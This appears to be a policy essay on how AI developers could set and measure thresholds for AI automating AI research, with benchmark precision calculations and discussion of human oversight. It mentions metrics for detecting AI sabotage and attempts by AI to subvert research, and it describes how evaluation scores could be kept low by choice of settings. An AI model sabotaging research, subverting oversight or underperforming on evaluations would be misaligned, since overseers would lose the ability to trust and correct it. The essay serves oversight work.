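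The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one level for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

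According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But none of these laws, as passed, sets a threshold for research automation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and follow their published frameworks, so each company chooses what to measure. The EU AI Act comes closest, in an explanatory passage that lists models "training other models" among possible risks.

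Some of the company thresholds implicitly include judgment. Anthropic's, for example, depends on whether a model could replace its research scientists, and a model that coded perfectly but chose hopeless experiments could not. But the definitions don't include a way to find out whether a model is close to the threshold or which ability it still lacks. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an older version of its threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

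One of those assessments was a survey of its staff. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

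In its July policy, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same steps. A more specific threshold based on research judgment could be one of these.

### Fourteen ways to track automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI's role in research, its effect on the pace of progress, and people's ability to oversee the work.

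| Source of the data | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; reductions in the computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
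| Company organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company uses its computing power; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do with and without human approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, because none tracks automation perfectly. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and they ask for more tests of how well AI systems generate and select research ideas. TasteVal and TASTE are tests of this kind.

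Chan and colleagues propose a survey of high-stakes decisions that would show whether AI is taking over the direction of research in practice. For each major decision, such as launching a large training run, the company would ask its researchers what the AI contributed. The AI might have written the options that people chose from, or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. A rising share of adopted recommendations would be a clear sign that people are handing over judgment, but it wouldn't show that the AI's judgment is good. Researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and their answers would reveal a lot about company strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the answers confidentially.

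Counting researchers is easier than measuring judgment but would probably give a late warning. Companies may keep hiring researchers while AI still needs people to set its direction, because each person becomes more valuable as AI does more of the other work. The number of researchers might fall only after AI no longer needs them.

The comparison of people, AI and mixed teams could measure dependence on human judgment most directly. If an expert and a model together do much better than the model alone, the expert is still contributing something. What that contribution is depends on what the expert is allowed to do. To learn about judgment, the researchers would have to limit the expert to choosing experiments and interpreting results.

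### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger has to measure an ability that matters in real research, precisely enough for a company to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. It has to go off while there is still time to act, and it should be hard to cheat on or train for. Someone outside the company should also be able to run it, since a company that must take expensive steps when a score gets too high has a reason to prefer low scores.

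The table applies these requirements to the tests described earlier. "Fixed-programmer tests" means TasteVal. "Next-step tests" means Anthropic's replays of its researchers' sessions and LabBench's biology records.

| Candidate | Tracks real ability? | Precise enough? | Early enough? | Hard to game? | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-programmer tests | Partly: tests choice of experiments, but on small problems with a clear score | Not yet: eight tasks | Yes, if the cut-off is low | Fairly: private tasks, audited runs | Yes |
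| Predicting results | One part of judgment only | Yes, with over 1,000 experiments | Unclear: no human level to compare with | Fairly, if the experiments are new | Yes, cheaply |
| Judging proposals | Uncertain: tests agreement with a few researchers | No: 92 pairs | Yes: needs no experiments | Poorly: a model can learn the raters' habits | Yes |
| Rating ideas after execution | Yes, for the ideas tested | No: 43 projects | No: takes months | Well: the ideas have to work | Yes, at high cost |
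| Next-step tests on laboratory records | Yes, though from selected moments | Weakly: 129 detours, or 20 biology tasks | Yes | Fairly, while the records stay private | Only with the laboratory's records |

TasteVal is currently the best candidate. Rating finished projects would be more convincing, but a model could be out of date before the ratings arrived. The next-step tests use real decisions, but a company would have to give an outsider some of its most sensitive records, and in Anthropic's version a Claude model does the grading.

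TasteVal is also affordable. At $282 a run, testing a model like Claude Opus 5.5 six times on each of the eight tasks costs about $13,500. The main obstacle for other evaluators is that P-Zero Research keeps the tasks secret. P-Zero could run the test itself for a regulator, or another organisation could write its own tasks and recruit its own experts. Scores from the two versions wouldn't be interchangeable, though. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the multiplier depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the Coder and the skill of the experts.

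Benchmark makers usually worry about inflated scores. TasteVal addresses that problem with private tasks and cheating audits, but a developer could still train a model on similar tasks. The model's score might then rise faster than its judgment in real research.

A warning threshold would also give a company a reason to keep its score down, which it could easily do without breaking any rule, for example by testing at a low reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 1.29x at its highest reasoning setting but 0.58x at its lowest, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A model that refuses some tasks, as Opus 5.5 did with one of the eight, is also harder to assess. Any rule based on TasteVal would therefore have to fix the reasoning setting, the Coder and the treatment of refusals in advance. It should also set a generous spending limit,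 because Jaffe and Sherburn think models might do significantly better if they could spend as much per run as an expert costs.

### How precise are the two leading tests?

Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30x, with a 95% interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. Since models improve by doubling, the useful way to measure this interval is in doublings:

log₂(4.37 / 1.15) ≈ 1.9 doublings

1.9 doublings × 3.0 months per doubling ≈ 5.8 months

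Suppose a company had promised to act when a model reached 2x. If Opus 5.5's true multiplier is 4.37x, the company's models would have been due to pass 2x more than three months before Opus 5.5 came out. If it is 1.15x, they would need more than two further months. The company could therefore only place the date within a window of about half a year. The doubling time is also uncertain, and across its interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, the length of that window ranges from about three to almost ten months.

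More tasks would narrow the interval. Its width, measured in doublings, should shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so using 32 tasks instead of eight would roughly halve the width, giving an interval of about 1.6x to 3.2x. This assumes the new tasks vary as much as the old ones. With two experts on each of the 24 new tasks, at $9,123 per attempt, the expert runs would cost about $440,000, which a government or a large AI company could easily afford.

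A cheaper option is to compare each new model with an older model instead of with the experts. An unusual task tends to raise or lower every model's multiplier together, so the ratio of two models' multipliers should be steadier than either multiplier. A company could promise to act when a model is, say, four times as efficient as one it already understands well. But this threshold would have no fixed relation to human ability.

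A TASTE score is a percentage of pairs, so its margin of error follows from the usual formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the model's score and n is the number of pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on 92 pairs, so the margin is 10 percentage points. Its true rate of agreement could therefore be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 70%, which is close to the estimated 77% for human researchers. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many pairs, or about 370.

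Such wide margins cause false alarms when a company tests many models. If the threshold is 77% and a model's true rate is 70%, the model would still reach the threshold by luck about 8% of the time. If a company tested ten such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the threshold would be more than half.

Collecting 370 pairs would not be hard. Baig and colleagues planned for four researchers to spend ten minutes each on every proposal. At that rate, their 135 proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time, and four times as many would take about 360. But if the same two researchers supplied most of the labels again, more pairs would only measure agreement with those two more precisely. It would be better to spend the extra hours on getting labels from more researchers than on getting more labels from the same few.

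### Would the warning come too late?

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled in speed, while people still make the most important choices. If Anthropic had set its warning threshold at AI matching its researchers in every part of judgment, that threshold might still not have been reached.

The acceleration threshold may have been triggered late. Zinner reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026),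 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's wider assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. A threshold that has to wait for expert judgment looks even harder to apply in time than this one, which is based on speed.

This is a strong objection to using judgment as the only threshold. Lowering the cut-off from 1x to 0.5x, half the experts' efficiency, gives three more months' notice. GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28x in December 2025, so with a doubling every three months, the leading models would have reached 0.5x around late February 2026 and 1x around late May. But METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, before either point, and three months is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

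A judgment threshold would warn of a different event, when AI research stops depending on human direction. While people choose the problems and decide which results to believe, they limit how much research the AI can do and know roughly what it is doing and why. A company could lose both this limit and this knowledge without any sudden change in its rate of progress. For example, its researchers might approve a growing share of the AI's proposals each month until their approval was a formality.

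Anthropic has warned investors about this loss of understanding. Zinner quotes the company as saying it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI produces more work to check while people lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it.

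The two events call for different steps. When progress accelerates, a company needs better security and more time to test each model. When AI no longer needs human direction, the company has to choose which decisions people will still make. It might require human approval for every large training run, publish a list of actions the AI may never take alone, and keep enough experienced researchers to understand what the AI proposes.

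A score of 1x on TasteVal would be weak evidence that this second event had happened, because an expert may still have something to add on a problem where a model does better. Opus 5.5 scores well above 1x, yet people still set the research priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic.

P-Zero could get closer by adding runs in which an expert and a model direct the Coder together:

value of human direction = GPU hours the model needs alone / GPU hours it needs with the expert

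If a model reaches a certain score in 30 hours alone and in 20 with an expert, human direction makes it 1.5 times as fast. A company could promise to act when this figure falls below, say, 1.1x on average. This test would be more relevant than a contest between experts and models. Sixteen expert runs, two for each of eight tasks, would cost around $150,000, but eight tasks are far too few to distinguish 1.1x from 1.0x, so the test would need more. To measure judgment in choosing problems, the company would have to rely on its own records of who proposed each project and how it turned out.

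### One cut-off, several measures or acceleration itself?

A single cut-off is the easiest rule to state and enforce, because everyone knows in advance what will happen at 2x and the company can't reinterpret the result afterwards. But it can suggest more precision than the measurement has. The gap between METR's figure of 1.97 and Anthropic's cut-off of 2 is meaningless, because METR later estimated that the acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

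Requiring several measures to agree reduces false alarms, but it also delays real ones. Suppose there are three tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting that a model has crossed the line and a 10% chance of going off when it hasn't. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Detects a real crossing | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 99% | 27% |
| At least two tests | 90% | 3% |
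| All three tests | 51% | 0.1% |

Two out of three looks like the best compromise, but existing judgment tests don't fit the example well because they measure different parts of judgment. They can give conflicting results without any being wrong, as TasteVal and TASTE did for Claude Opus 5. Requiring both tests to agree would have delayed a warning, perhaps for years, until models shared the preferences of ten safety researchers. Voting makes more sense among tests that measure the same thing, such as three sets of TasteVal-style tasks from three organisations. This would also make gaming harder, because a developer would have to train for all three.

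Measuring acceleration directly avoids the question of which abilities matter. If AI has doubled the speed of progress, the danger is much the same whether the cause was better code or better judgment. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's existing threshold.

However, this measurement is slow, because benchmark scores can show that research sped up only after the research has produced a model. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators" and that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for this purpose because, as Kinniment and colleagues report, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

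Anthropic deals with the delay by counting expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. That is sensible, but it makes the decision much harder to check. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the evidence METR saw but could not publish. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Outsiders can run TasteVal on any public model, but they have to take Anthropic's forecasts largely on trust.

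Better access to information inside AI companies would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If other companies did the same, evaluators could compare them by the same standard, though the public would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed to publish.

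Given these weaknesses, a judgment measure works best as an early trigger for an inexpensive step, with acceleration triggering the expensive ones. For example, a company could promise that when any of its models, released or not, passes 1x on a TasteVal-style test, it will measure the value of human direction within two months and give outside evaluators the results and its records of who has been proposing experiments. A false alarm would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and take up some researchers' time. If the judgment test missed a real change, the acceleration threshold would still be in place.
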